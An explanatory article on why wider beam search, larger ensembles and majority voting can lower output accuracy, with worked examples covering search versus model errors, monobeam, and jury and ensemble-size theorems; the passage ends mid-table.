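# Why more inference computation can make a model's output less accurate: beam search and ensembles

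## Beam search, ensembles and the expectation that more computation helps

Inference computation is the computation used to run a trained model, as opposed to training it. There are two common ways to use more of it without changing the model. One is to examine more candidate outputs before returning one, and beam search is the classic method for this. The other is to run several models, or one model several times, and combine the results, which is called an ensemble. Both usually improve the answers but sometimes make them worse.

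Machine translation is a clear example of more search producing worse output. In *What Do You Get When You Cross Beam Search with Nucleus Sampling?*, Shaham and Levy (2021) ran one English-to-French network on a standard test set at different beam widths, meaning the number of partial translations the search keeps at each step. They scored the translations with BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human reference, with a penalty for translations that are too short. The network scored 40.8 at widths of 3 and 4, 38.7 at 80, and 11.8 at 320, which takes roughly a hundred times as much computation as a width of 3 or 4.

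Taking a vote over many runs can also lower accuracy when a wrong answer is more common than the right one. In *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024) had the language model GPT-3.5 check factual claims, each with four possible verdicts, and took the most frequent verdict over many runs. On one claim, a single run gave the right verdict 34% of the time and one particular wrong verdict 56% of the time. If the runs are independent, a vote among three of them is right about 31% of the time, a vote among 101 is right less than 1% of the time, and the figure keeps falling towards zero as more runs are added. Chen and colleagues chose that claim to illustrate the effect, but the effect can be common. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) increased the number of votes from one to 64 on a hard science test. Accuracy fell on more than half of the questions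 for each of two small language models, although average accuracy over the whole test rose slightly.

### How a model produces an output

Language models and neural translation systems write one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary, often of about 32,000 entries. Given the input $x$ and the tokens written so far, the network computes a probability for every entry in the vocabulary as the next token, including an end marker that finishes the output. The chain rule of probability turns these one-step predictions into a probability for a whole output $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$:

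$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, x)$$

In practice, programs add the logarithms of the factors, because a product of many small numbers soon becomes too small for a computer to store accurately. The model score is the probability of the whole output, or the logarithm of that probability. The mode is the output with the highest model score. Every factor is below 1, so each additional token lowers the score, which gives short outputs an advantage.

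Finding the mode by scoring every possible output is impractical because there are too many outputs. *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) illustrates the scale with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which allows $32{,}000^{20}$ outputs of twenty tokens. That is about $10^{90}$, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Dynamic programming, the usual shortcut for simpler problems such as labelling the parts of speech in a sentence, doesn't work either. If the next token depended only on the last one or two, two partial outputs with the same ending would continue with the same probabilities, and the program could keep only the better one. In a neural network the next probabilities depend on everything written so far, so the program can't merge partial outputs in this way. Stahlberg and Byrne built a search that is certain to find the mode without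 scoring every output, but it is a research tool and too slow for everyday translation.

### Greedy decoding and beam search

The cheapest practical method is greedy decoding:

1. Start with an empty output.
2. Run the network to get a probability for each possible next token.
3. Append the token with the highest probability.
4. If that token is the end marker, return the output. Otherwise go back to step 2.

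Greedy decoding runs the network once per token and can never take a choice back. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Machine Translation*, a chapter of their textbook on language processing, illustrate this weakness with an invented vocabulary of two words, "yes" and "ok", plus the end marker. The first token is "yes" with probability 0.5 and "ok" with probability 0.4, so greedy decoding takes "yes". The probability is then spread more evenly, and the best continuation, a second "yes", has a probability of only 0.4, so the finished output "yes yes" scores 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. After "ok", a second "ok" has a probability of 0.7, so "ok ok" scores 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28. Greedy decoding misses "ok ok", the mode, because it begins with the less likely first word.

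Beam search postpones the commitment. With a beam width of $k$ and a vocabulary of $V$ tokens it works as follows:

1. Start with a list that holds one empty output, with a log-probability of 0.
2. For each unfinished output in the list, run the network and form all $V$ one-token extensions. Add the log-probability of the new token to the running total. Carry finished outputs over unchanged.
3. Rank these candidates, of which there are at most $k \times V$, keep the $k$ with the highest totals and discard the rest.
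4. If the best output in the list ends with the end marker, return it. Otherwise go back to step 2.

Some versions stop later, once every output in the list is finished. The discarding in step 3 is called pruning, and it happens before the search has computed how the discarded outputs would end. A beam width of 1 is the same as greedy decoding. A width of 2 is enough to solve the "yes" and "ok" example, because both first words survive the first step and "ok ok" moves to the top of the list at the second step with 0.28.

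Computation grows in proportion to the beam width $k$, since each step needs up to $k$ runs of the network, compared with one for greedy decoding. As expected, Stahlberg and Byrne found a width of 100 to be ten times slower than a width of 10. Memory use also grows with $k$, but it has a known limit, which is a large part of the method's appeal. Jurafsky and Martin trace beam search to work by Lowerre in 1976 and still describe it as the most common decoding method for machine translation.

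Beam search is also used outside language. *Rectangle Search* (Lemons, Ruml and colleagues, 2023) applies it to sliding-tile puzzles and similar problems, where the program looks for a short sequence of moves and keeps a fixed number of positions at each depth. The ranking of these positions can include an estimate of the distance still to go, whereas the probability of a half-written translation covers only the part already written.

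### Ensembles

An ensemble combines the predictions of several members, each of which is one model or one run of a model. The program either averages the members' probabilities or takes a vote on their finished answers.

Averaging is the older practice in translation. At each step the program asks all $K$ members for their next-token probabilities and uses the mean:

$$P_{\text{ens}}(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, x) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} P_i(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, x)$$

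Greedy decoding or beam search then runs on these averages as it would on one model's probabilities. Some systems instead add up the members' log-probabilities, which amounts to a geometric mean, so a single member can nearly rule out a token by giving it a probability near zero. The survey *Neural Machine Translation* (Stahlberg, 2019) describes the members as usually sharing one design and one set of training data, and differing only in their random starting weights and the order of the training examples. An ensemble of $K$ models needs $K$ runs of the network in place of one, so four members at a beam width of 5 need up to 20 runs for every token. Tencent's entry in a 2018 translation competition combined up to 72 models.

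A majority vote works on complete answers. With $N$ answers $z_1, \dots, z_N$ to the same question, it returns

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[z_i = a]$$

that is, the answer that occurs most often. Despite the name, the winner doesn't need more than half of the votes. The voters can be different models, but with language models they are more often repeated runs of one model. The program picks each token at random in proportion to its probability, so that the runs differ, and then compares only the final answers. The name for this in the literature is self-consistency. It costs $N$ complete answers. Since the runs don't depend on each other they can go in parallel, and then the bill grows with $N$ while the waiting time may hardly change. Voting also needs answers that can coincide, such as a number or a multiple-choice letter. Two essays will almost never match.

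### Why people expect improvement

A wider beam should help because it gives a promising output more chances to survive a weak start. Yang, Huang and Ma (2018), in *Breaking the Beam Search Curse*, describe the intuition that a larger beam explores more candidates and so should produce a better translation. In the older statistical systems, according to Koehn and Knowles (2017) in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, a larger beam typically improved both the model score and the quality of the translation, with diminishing returns. Researchers kept beam search and this expectation when they moved to neural systems, but in these systems quality falls once the beam passes a certain width.

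The argument for averaging is statistical. Suppose each of $n$ members makes an error with variance $\sigma^2$. If the errors are independent, the variance of their average is $\sigma^2/n$. If every pair of errors has correlation $\rho$, it is

$$\sigma^2 \left( \rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n} \right)$$

which still falls as $n$ grows, but levels off at $\rho\sigma^2$. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, apply this formula to the share of correct answers among repeated attempts at a problem. With a correlation of 0.1, any number of attempts pins that share down no better than ten independent ones would. So correlation makes extra members less useful, but by this reasoning it never makes them harmful. Stahlberg gives the informal version, that different models make different mistakes and the others can outvote the one that is wrong.

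The law of large numbers provides a similar argument for voting. If there are only two possible answers and each voter is independently right with probability 0.6, a majority vote of three is right 64.8% of the time, and this figure approaches 100% as the number of voters grows. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, says that under self-consistency, accuracy "improves monotonically with N", the number of sampled answers. It adds that the correct answer can win the vote even when the model is right only 30% of the time, provided that its wrong answers are spread over many alternatives. That condition was not met in the fact-checking case, where the model was right 34% of the time but its wrong answers were concentrated on one verdict.

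The variance argument has the same gap. A smaller variance means that the average lies closer to the value around which the members scatter, but that value may be wrong. If all the members err in the same direction, a large ensemble just reproduces their shared error more consistently.

### A higher score and a better output

Both arguments fail to distinguish two things that a program can get wrong. The program always has a scorer, which ranks the candidates. In plain beam search, the scorer is the model's own probability. Many translation systems divide the log-probability by the length of the output (length normalisation) to avoid favouring short outputs. In best-of-N, where the program generates $N$ complete outputs and returns the one with the highest score, the scorer is often a reward model, a separate network trained to rate answers. When the candidates are themselves computer programs,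 the scorer can be a set of tests.

A search error is a failure to find the output that the scorer ranks highest. A model error occurs when the scorer ranks a worse output above a better one. More search can remove search errors but not model errors, and it can expose model errors by finding worse outputs that the scorer ranks higher.

The "yes" and "ok" example shows how this can happen. Greedy decoding returned "yes yes", which was a search error because "ok ok" had the higher score. Suppose "yes yes" was the right answer. Then the model also ranked the two outputs wrongly, and greedy decoding was right only because the two errors cancelled. A beam width of 2 fixes the search error and therefore returns the wrong answer, "ok ok".

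Voting fits the same description if the model's probability of giving each answer is treated as its score. In the fact-checking case, a single run gave the top-ranked verdict, which was wrong, 56% of the time and the correct verdict 34% of the time. Adding votes makes the top-ranked verdict more likely to win, so the final verdict is correct less often. Yet over ten runs, the correct verdict has a 98% chance of appearing at least once. Bay and Yearick base their analysis on this gap between having a correct answer among the samples and being able to identify it.

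Widening a beam changes only how well the program searches for high-scoring outputs, whereas adding a model to an ensemble that averages probabilities changes the scores themselves. The new ranking of outputs can therefore be better or worse than the old one, even if the search is perfect.

Judging whether one output is better than another requires a measure independent of the scorer. For translation this is usually BLEU, which only roughly approximates human judgement, but a fall from 40.8 to 11.8 is too large to be an artefact of the measure. For questions with a known answer it is accuracy, the share answered correctly. Work on ensembles often reports cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the correct answer or token, where lower is better. Cross-entropy can improve while accuracy stays the same, because probabilities can shift without changing which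 answer ranks first.

Widening the beam can lower the model score of the output, so a loss of quality doesn't always come from model errors. Stahlberg notes that beam search isn't guaranteed to find an output that scores at least as high as the one from greedy decoding, and Lemons and colleagues report that in their puzzles a wider beam sometimes returns a worse solution. When quality falls as the beam widens, the model score of the output helps identify the cause. If the score rose, the search worked and the model gave a higher score to a worse output. If the score also fell, pruning removed a path that the narrower beam had kept.

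## Proofs and puzzles: how a wider beam can lose a better answer

A small invented model shows how a wider beam can return an output with a lower model score than a narrower beam would. The first token is A with probability 0.5, B with probability 0.4 or C with probability 0.1. The token after A is u, v or w, with probabilities 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33. The token after B is u or v, with probabilities 0.55 and 0.45. The end marker has a probability of 0.95 after "A u" and 0.5 after every other pair of tokens, where many other tokens share the remaining 0.5.

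| Beam width | Kept after the first token | Kept after the second token | Output returned | Model score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A (0.5) | A u (0.17) | A u | 0.1615 |
| 2 | A (0.5), B (0.4) | B u (0.22), B v (0.18) | B u | 0.11 |
| 3 | A (0.5), B (0.4), C (0.1) | B u (0.22), B v (0.18), A u (0.17) | A u | 0.1615 |

At a width of 1, the search drops B immediately, so it ranks the continuations of A only against each other. At a width of 2, it also keeps B. B splits its probability between two continuations, while A splits its probability among three, so both of B's continuations rank above "A u" and the search drops "A u". The ranking doesn't reflect that "A u" is almost certain to end there, while B's continuations will lose half their probability at the next step. A width of 3 is enough to keep "A u".

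The model itself ranks "A u" first throughout, so the loss at width 2 is purely a search error.

### How wide is wide enough

Beyond some width, this can't happen. A partial output's probability can't rise as tokens are added, a property that Meister, Vieira and Cotterell (2020) call monotonicity in *Best-First Beam Search*. So if the mode has probability $p$, every partial output leading to it has probability at least $p$. Partial outputs of the same length are mutually exclusive, so their probabilities sum to at most 1, and at most $1/p$ of them can have probability $p$ or more. A beam of width $1/p$, rounded down, therefore always keeps the mode. In the example, $1/0.1615$ is about 6.2, so a width of six is guaranteed to be enough, though three also works.

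This guarantee is of little use for long outputs. If the mode has a probability of one in a million, the guarantee applies only from a beam width of a million. Below that, widening the beam can lower the score as well as raise it.

Some constructed cases need enormous widths. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) gives an example in which a separate guidance function, instead of the model's probability, ranks the partial outputs. For outputs of $H$ tokens, beam search fails at every width up to $2^{H/2-1}$, or 524,288 for 40 tokens, because by the halfway point it has discarded every partial output with the right first token. A width of 1 would be enough if the guidance function instead measured the highest reward each partial output could still reach.

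### Cuckoo nodes in the 15-puzzle

We can't learn from constructed examples how often a wider beam does worse in practice. Puzzles are convenient for counting these cases because a solution's score is also the measure of its quality. Lemons, Linares López and colleagues (2022), in *Beam Search: Faster and Monotonic*, used the 15-puzzle, in which the player slides fifteen numbered tiles around a four-by-four board until they are in order.

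Their search ranks each position, or node, by

$$f = g + h$$

where $g$ is the cost of the moves made so far and $h$ is an estimate of the cost still to come. Lower is better. For the 15-puzzle, $h$ adds up how many squares each tile is from its proper place. A move shifts one tile by one square, so this sum never exceeds the number of moves needed. An estimate that never exceeds the true remaining cost is called admissible. It can still be far too low, and by different amounts for different positions.

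These uneven errors can make a wider beam lose a better answer. The wider beam admits an extra position, whose children may have estimates that are much too low. Those children then take the places of children that the narrower beam would have kept. Lemons and colleagues call nodes that displace others in this way cuckoo nodes, after the bird whose chicks push the other eggs out of the nest. In the example above, "B u" and "B v" are the cuckoo nodes.

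Lemons and colleagues identify a second cause. Ordinary beam search stops at the first level where it finds a solution, even if the beam still holds positions that could lead to a lower-cost one further down. A search with a narrower beam may miss the early solution, continue and find the lower-cost one. This can happen only when moves differ in cost, because if all moves cost the same, a deeper solution always has a higher total cost.

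Lemons and colleagues ran every width from 30 to 1,000 on a standard set of 100 puzzles and counted a width as ill-behaved if its solution had a higher cost than the solution at the next smaller width. On average, 30% of the widths were ill-behaved, with a median of 31% and a range of 5% to 44% across puzzles. Since the cost can rise, fall or stay the same, they describe this rate as close to random chance.

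Yet solution cost generally fell as the beam widened. This is consistent with the 30% figure, which comes from comparing neighbouring widths. Going from 500 places to 501 adds only 0.2% to the computation and is unlikely to help much, but it can still reshuffle the beam. The 30% therefore describes how unpredictable a tiny increase is, not the chance that doubling the width does harm.

A follow-up by Lemons, Linares López and colleagues, *Trading Monotonicity for Cost in Beam Search*, covers larger differences in width. They compared all pairs of widths from 1 to 1,000, using a rank correlation that they describe as the probability that the wider beam's solution costs no more. A value of 1 means that a wider beam never did worse. The 15-puzzle with equal move costs scored 0.76. Neighbouring widths make up only a tiny fraction of the pairs, so many of the cases where the wider beam did worse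 must involve widths further apart. A puzzle about sorting a stack of 20 pancakes by flipping the top part scored 1.00, so wider beams almost never did worse there. The researchers don't know which features of a problem explain the difference.

### A beam search that never gets worse

Lemons and colleagues' 2022 paper also offers a cure, an algorithm called monobeam. It treats the beam as a row of numbered slots and fills them in order:

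1. Put the starting position in slot 1.
2. Expand the position in slot 1, which means generating its children, and put them in a pool. Move the best child from the pool into slot 1 of the next beam.
3. Expand the position in slot 2, add its children to whatever is left in the pool, and move the best one into slot 2 of the next beam. Do the same for each further slot.
4. Whenever a child is a solution, record it if it is cheaper than the best one so far. Solutions don't take up slots.
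5. Repeat from step 2 on the new beam until no position in it has an $f$ below the cost of the best recorded solution. Then return that solution.

Widening the beam is guaranteed never to make the returned solution worse. The proof relies on the order in which the slots are filled. The choice for slot 1 depends only on the children of slot 1, the choice for slot 2 only on the children of slots 1 and 2, and so on. Later slots therefore can't affect earlier ones, so a search with $k+1$ slots has the same positions in its first $k$ slots, level by level, as a search with $k$ slots, for as long as both are running.

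The wider search could still lose the better answer by stopping too early. Suppose it has found a solution in its extra slot, and a lower-cost one lies ahead in the first $k$ slots. Because the estimate is admissible, a position on the way to the lower-cost solution has an $f$ no higher than that solution's cost, and so below the recorded solution's cost. The stopping rule therefore keeps the search going until it reaches the lower-cost solution. If the estimate could be too high, the search might stop too soon and the guarantee would fail. Monobeam also raises a child's $f$ to its parent's whenever it would be lower, so $f$ never falls along a path.

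This argument applies to text as well as puzzles. If a token's cost is its negative log-probability, the lowest-cost complete path is the mode. Meister and colleagues point out that standard beam search for text in effect estimates future cost as zero, which is admissible because no token has a negative cost. In the three-token example, monobeam at width 2 puts "A u" in slot 1, because B's children haven't entered the pool yet, and then puts "B u" in slot 2. It returns "A u" with probability 0.1615, the same result as at width 1.

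### What the guarantee costs

The drawback is that monobeam must sometimes drop a higher-scoring candidate. In the example it drops "B v", with 0.18, and keeps "A u", with 0.17. If "B v" were certain to end there, ordinary beam search with a width of 2 would find the new mode, with a score of 0.18. Monobeam would still return 0.1615 at that width and would need a width of 3 to match it. The guarantee compares monobeam only with itself at smaller widths, so ordinary beam search may find a higher-scoring answer at any particular width.

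Lemons and colleagues measured this loss of performance at eight widths from 30 to 100,000. On the 15-puzzle with all moves counted equally, monobeam generally found longer solutions than ordinary beam search at the smallest widths and took more time to find them, but the two methods converged as the beam widened. In blocks world, where the program rearranges stacks of blocks, monobeam did noticeably worse at widths of 30, 100 and 300 and about the same above that. The two methods differed little on pancake stacks. When moving a tile in the 15-puzzle counted as much as the number on it, monobeam did better at smaller widths, and ordinary beam search did better only from a width of 10,000. Lemons and colleagues call the overall loss "noticeable but modest", and note that puzzle-like problems are overrepresented in their tests.

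If slot 1 runs out of children because its position is a dead end, it stays empty for the rest of the search, since filling it from a higher slot could let the wider part of the beam interfere with the narrower part. Removing duplicates can cause the same interference. Programs usually discard a position that they have already reached by a shorter path, even if the earlier copy was in a higher slot. Lemons and colleagues give a case in which a width of 1 finds a solution and a width of 2, with ordinary duplicate removal, finds none. Monobeam therefore records the slot of each position and discards a duplicate only if the earlier copy came from the same slot or a lower one.

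The follow-up paper explores compromises that apply the slot rule to only part of the beam. With a width of $w$, Mono-floor fills the first $w-n$ slots one at a time and the last $n$ by ordinary ranking, and its solution is never worse than that of the fully monotonic method with $w-n$ slots. Mono-onward fills the first $n$ slots by ordinary ranking and the rest one at a time, so once the width reaches a fixed $n$, widening the beam further can't make the solution worse. The table gives the rank correlation between width and solution quality for some of the problems tested.

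| Problem | Ordinary ranking | Mono-floor, n = 30 | Mono-floor, n = 300 | Mono-onward, n = 30 | Mono-onward, n = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15-puzzle, equal costs | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| 15-puzzle, cost equal to tile number | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Blocks world | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| 20 pancakes, equal costs | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

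Average solution costs mostly fell between those of the ordinary and fully monotonic methods, as Lemons and colleagues had hoped. But a large unprotected part can undo the benefit. With $n = 300$, mono-floor was slightly less monotonic than ordinary ranking in two of the four rows. Mono-onward may instead get stuck with a bad start. On one 15-puzzle with $n = 50$, some widths below 50 gave better solutions than a width of 50, and the search needed a much wider beam to match them. Choosing $n$ well requires knowing the problem in advance.

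### From never worse to the best

A search that never gets worse may still never find the best solution, or any solution. Thomas, Wissow and colleagues set out the stronger guarantees in *Bounded-Suboptimal Beam Search*. A complete algorithm always finds a solution if one exists. An optimal algorithm returns a solution with the lowest possible cost. A bounded-suboptimal algorithm returns a solution that costs at most a chosen multiple of the optimum, such as 1.5 times. Ordinary beam search offers none of these guarantees. It discards positions because the beam is full, without proof that they are useless, so it can discard every path to a solution (Zhou and Hansen, 2005, *Beam-Stack Search*).

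One remedy is to repeat the search with less pruning each time. *Complete Anytime Beam Search* (Zhang, 1998) does this, and a later version doubles the beam width each round and keeps the best solution found so far. Keeping the best result is also the simplest protection against a bad width. Running widths of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64 takes 127 units of computation, compared with 64 for a width of 64 alone, but the final score can't be lower than that of any of the seven runs. But guaranteeing the optimum may require more rounds, until almost nothing is pruned. Zhou and Hansen point out that a breadth-first search then typically needs memory that grows exponentially with depth.

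Their own method, beam-stack search, saves memory by discarding positions and returning to them later. For each level, it records the range of $f$ values that it has admitted to the next. When the search runs out of useful positions, it returns to the deepest level with discarded children and admits the next range. It finds a first solution as fast as ordinary beam search, then improves on it until it has proved the best one optimal. Memory stays proportional to depth times width, but the number of returns can grow exponentially with depth because the program still has to generate the discarded positions. Furcy and Koenig (2005), in *Limited Discrepancy Beam Search*, also add backtracking to make beam search complete within a fixed memory. They report that their method tends to find shorter paths than beam search because it can use wider beams.

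Rectangle search avoids choosing a width. In each round it expands one more position at every depth it has reached, then opens a new depth and expands as many positions there as at the others. Lemons and colleagues prove that, with an admissible estimate, it is complete and its last solution is optimal. It reports a new solution only if that solution beats the previous one, so extra time never makes the answer worse. It did especially well on sliding-tile puzzles, where it could leave a misleading region without exploring all of it. On a map made of many rooms, it wasted effort by returning to rooms near the start instead of moving on.

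Thomas and colleagues keep the fixed width but admit a position to the beam only if its $f$ is within the chosen multiple of the lowest $f$ among all positions not yet expanded. That lowest value can't exceed the optimal cost, so any solution found in the beam is within the bound. If the beam empties, a new one starts from the position with the lowest $f$. On the 15-puzzle, this method and two relatives of rectangle search beat established methods for a range of bounds, though not when the bound was so tight that it practically required an optimal solution. The program must store positions outside the beam, so it loses the fixed memory limit of ordinary beam search. With narrow beams, a looser bound sometimes made the search slower, so Thomas and colleagues list non-monotonic performance among the method's limitations.

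### Path cost is not text quality

All of these guarantees concern the cost of a path. In the 15-puzzle, where every move costs the same, a solution of 50 moves is better than one of 60. For text, a lower-cost path is only a more probable output, so monobeam could ensure that a translation's model score never falls as the beam widens, but not that the translation improves. Meister and colleagues describe the errors of beam search as often beneficial, because beam search frequently gives better text than an exact search for the most probable output. A cuckoo that displaces the most probable translation might therefore improve the result.

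The 30% rate doesn't carry over to text either. It comes from one puzzle with one way of estimating the distance to the goal, and the pancake results show how much the choice of puzzle matters. Exact search can determine how often beam search misses the mode in translation.

Length normalisation can make a score rise as the output gets longer. The search then can't safely stop as soon as a finished output leads the list, because an unfinished one may still overtake it. The arguments for monobeam and for a width of $1/p$ both assume that extending an output never improves its score, so as they stand they don't apply to length-normalised scores.

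## Theorems on ensemble size: when another member helps and when it hurts

The guarantees for search don't carry over to ensembles, because each new member changes the scores. The oldest theorem about adding members dates from 1785, when the French mathematician Condorcet set out to prove that a larger jury reaches the right verdict more often. *Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2019) states the modern version. If every voter is right with the same probability $p > 1/2$, independently of the others, then the probability of a correct majority grows with the size of the group and tends to 1.

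In the earlier two-answer example, where each member is right with probability 0.6, accuracy rises from 64.8% with three votes to 68.3% with five. If each member is right with probability 0.4, accuracy falls from 35.2% to 31.7%, and it keeps falling towards zero as more members are added.

To see why, take an odd number of voters, $2m-1$, and add two more. The newcomers can change the result only if one side leads by a single vote and both newcomers vote for the other side. Counting the cases in which they correct a wrong majority, and subtracting those in which they spoil a right one, gives the change in accuracy:

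$$\binom{2m-1}{m}\,\bigl(p(1-p)\bigr)^m\,(2p-1)$$

Only the last factor can be negative, so adding voters raises accuracy when $p$ is above 1/2 and lowers it when $p$ is below. For $p = 0.6$, going from one voter to three raises accuracy by 0.24 × 0.2 = 0.048, or 4.8 percentage points.

The formula covers only odd group sizes because an even group can tie. If a coin toss settles ties, adding a fourth voter to a group of three does not change the group's accuracy. If a tie counts as an error, four voters with $p = 0.6$ are right only 47.5% of the time, compared with 60% for one voter. *Are Ensembles Getting Better All the Time?* (Mattei and Garreau, 2023) credits Condorcet with noticing that the pattern fails for even numbers.

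### Easy and hard questions together

A test has many questions, and $p$ differs between them. Suppose each member is right with probability 0.85 on half the questions and 0.45 on the other half, again with two possible answers and independent votes.

| Members | Accuracy on easy questions | Accuracy on hard questions | Accuracy on the whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.0% | 45.0% | 65.0% |
| 3 | 93.9% | 42.5% | 68.2% |
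| 5 | 97.3% | 40.7% | 69.0% |
| 7 | 98.8% | 39.2% | 69.0% |
| 25 | 100.0% | 30.6% | 65.3% |
| 101 | 100.0% | 15.6% | 57.8% |

Accuracy peaks at five members. Going from five to seven gains 1.45 points on the easy questions and loses 1.52 on the hard ones, so overall accuracy falls slightly. After that, accuracy on the easy questions has almost no room to rise, while accuracy on the hard ones keeps falling. With 25 members, the vote is about as accurate as a single member, and its accuracy approaches 50% as the number of members grows.

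Members' votes are correlated across the whole test. A member is right 65% of the time on average, but if one member gets a randomly chosen question right, the question is probably an easy one, and the chance that a second member also gets it right is 71%. Condorcet's theorem assumes independent votes, so it can't be applied to the whole test with $p = 0.65$. Doing so would predict 71.8% accuracy for three members and 100% in the limit.

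Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that the theorem's two premises, independence and competence, are in fundamental tension. In the example, the votes on any one question are independent, but the members are not competent on half of the questions. Over the whole test, the members are competent on average, but their votes are no longer independent. Dietrich and Spiekermann call the conclusion that huge groups are infallible an artefact of unjustified premises, though they defend the weaker conclusion that larger groups are more reliable.

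Even the weaker conclusion needs some limit on the number of hard questions. By the formula above, the gain on a question with $p = 0.55$ exactly offsets the loss on one with $p = 0.45$. Accuracy therefore never falls from one odd group size to the next if, for every distance $d > 0$, questions with $p = 1/2 + d$ are at least as common as questions with $p = 1/2 - d$. The example fails this condition because it has questions at 0.45 but none at 0.55.

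Probst and Boulesteix (2017), in *To tune or not to tune the number of trees*, describe the same pattern in random forests, which are ensembles of decision trees, each trained on a random resample of the training data. They illustrate it with six cases that a single tree gets wrong with probabilities 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.55 and 0.60. The average error is 27.5% with one tree, falls to 22.8% with seven and then climbs towards 33.3%. The increase comes from the cases that a single tree gets wrong slightly more than half the time. If a single tree is almost always wrong on a case, adding trees can barely raise the error on it, and Probst and Boulesteix note that the average error then typically keeps falling as the forest grows.

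### Why averaging helps under a convex loss

Mattei and Garreau ask whether an ensemble of $K$ members always does better than one of $K-1$. Their ensembles take the plain average of the predictions $\hat{y}_1, \dots, \hat{y}_K$, which can be numbers, such as forecast temperatures, or probabilities for each possible answer. A loss $L$ measures how bad a prediction is. It is convex if the loss of an average never exceeds the average of the losses. Squared error, cross-entropy and the Brier score are all convex. The Brier score is the squared difference between the predicted probability of an event and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

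The theorem also requires the members to be exchangeable, which means that reordering them does not change the joint probability distribution of their predictions. Independent members made by the same procedure meet this condition, such as the trees of a random forest or networks trained in the same way from different random starts.

The proof starts from an identity. Write $\bar{y}_{-j}$ for the average of all the predictions except the $j$th. The average of all $K$ predictions, $\bar{y}_K$, equals the average of these $K$ smaller averages:

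$$\bar{y}_K = \frac{\bar{y}_{-1} + \bar{y}_{-2} + \dots + \bar{y}_{-K}}{K}$$

For example, if three people guess 40, 60 and 80, the three possible pairs have averages of 50, 60 and 70. The average of those is 60, the same as the average of the three guesses. The rest of the proof takes three steps:

1. Because the loss is convex, the loss of the full average is at most the average loss of the $K$ smaller averages.
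2. The same inequality holds for the expected losses.
3. Because the members are exchangeable, all $K$ smaller averages have the same expected loss, which is that of an ensemble of $K-1$ members.

So the expected loss with $K$ members is never higher than with $K-1$. Mattei and Garreau trace the theorem to Marshall and Proschan, who proved a version of it in 1965 in work unrelated to ensembles.

An extra member can still make a particular prediction worse. If the true value in the guessing example is 50, the guesses 40 and 60 average to exactly the right answer, and adding the guess of 80 raises the average to 60, a squared error of 100. The three possible pairs have squared errors of 0, 100 and 400, which average about 167, so adding the third guess reduces the error on average but not for every pair. The guarantee applies to the expected loss before anyone knows which predictions the ensemble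 will contain.

Mattei and Garreau also prove a minimum gain for losses that curve upwards strongly enough. For squared error, if each member has variance $\sigma^2$ and every pair has correlation $\rho$, adding the $K$th member lowers the expected loss by

$$\frac{\sigma^2(1-\rho)}{K(K-1)}$$

With uncorrelated members, adding a second removes half of a single member's variance, adding a third removes a sixth, and adding a tenth removes a ninetieth. If the members are identical, their correlation $\rho$ is 1 and adding more doesn't reduce the variance.

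### Duplicated and unequal members

Equally good members are not enough for the theorem. Mattei and Garreau give a counterexample in which the first two members are independent and have the same distribution, while the third is a copy of the first. The average of all three is

$$\frac{2\hat{y}_1 + \hat{y}_2}{3}$$

If two members have uncorrelated errors with equal variance and a third is a copy of the first, the average of all three has a variance of (4 + 1)/9, or about 0.56, of one member's variance, compared with 0.50 for the first two alone. The copy adds no information and gives the first member's errors twice the weight of the second's, so it makes the ensemble worse under squared error.

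These members are not exchangeable, because the first and second are independent but the first and third are identical. Shuffling them at random would make the theorem apply. A random pair would consist of the two identical members a third of the time, so its expected variance would be 0.67, and adding the remaining member would reduce this to 0.56. In the original order, the third member hurts only because the first two are independent and so have a lower variance than a random pair has on average.

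The theorem also does not cover ensembles in which some members are known to be better than others. Suppose two independent forecasts are both right on average, but one has a variance of 1 and the other 9. Their plain average has a variance of 2.5, so adding the worse forecast to the better one more than doubles the expected squared error. A weighted average, with a weight of 0.9 on the better forecast and 0.1 on the worse, has a variance of 0.9, so the worse forecast does help when it has less influence. Mattei and Garreau recommend weighted averages in such cases, and also for boosting, where the order of the members matters because each one's training depends on the earlier ones.

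In the lecture slides *Ensembles in machine learning*, Mattei (2026) also excludes ensembles of different physical models for weather forecasting. Shuffling such models would make them exchangeable, but the guarantee would then compare the ensemble with a model picked at random. In the two-forecast example, a random pick has an expected variance of 5, so the plain average looks like an improvement. That comparison doesn't help someone who already knows which forecast is better.

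### Why accuracy can fall while cross-entropy improves

The loss that corresponds to accuracy, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, is not convex. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and one member gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 while another gives it 0.2. The first member is right and the second is wrong, so their average loss is 0.5. Their average probability for the right answer is 0.4, so the ensemble is wrong and its loss is 1.

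The two measures can therefore move in opposite directions on the same question. Suppose each member independently has a 40% chance of giving the right answer a probability of 0.8 and a 60% chance of giving it a probability of 0.2. The ensemble averages its members' probabilities and picks the answer with the higher average.

| Members | Accuracy | Cross-entropy (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0% | 1.05 |
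| 3 | 35.2% | 0.90 |
| Limit of many members | 0% | 0.82 |

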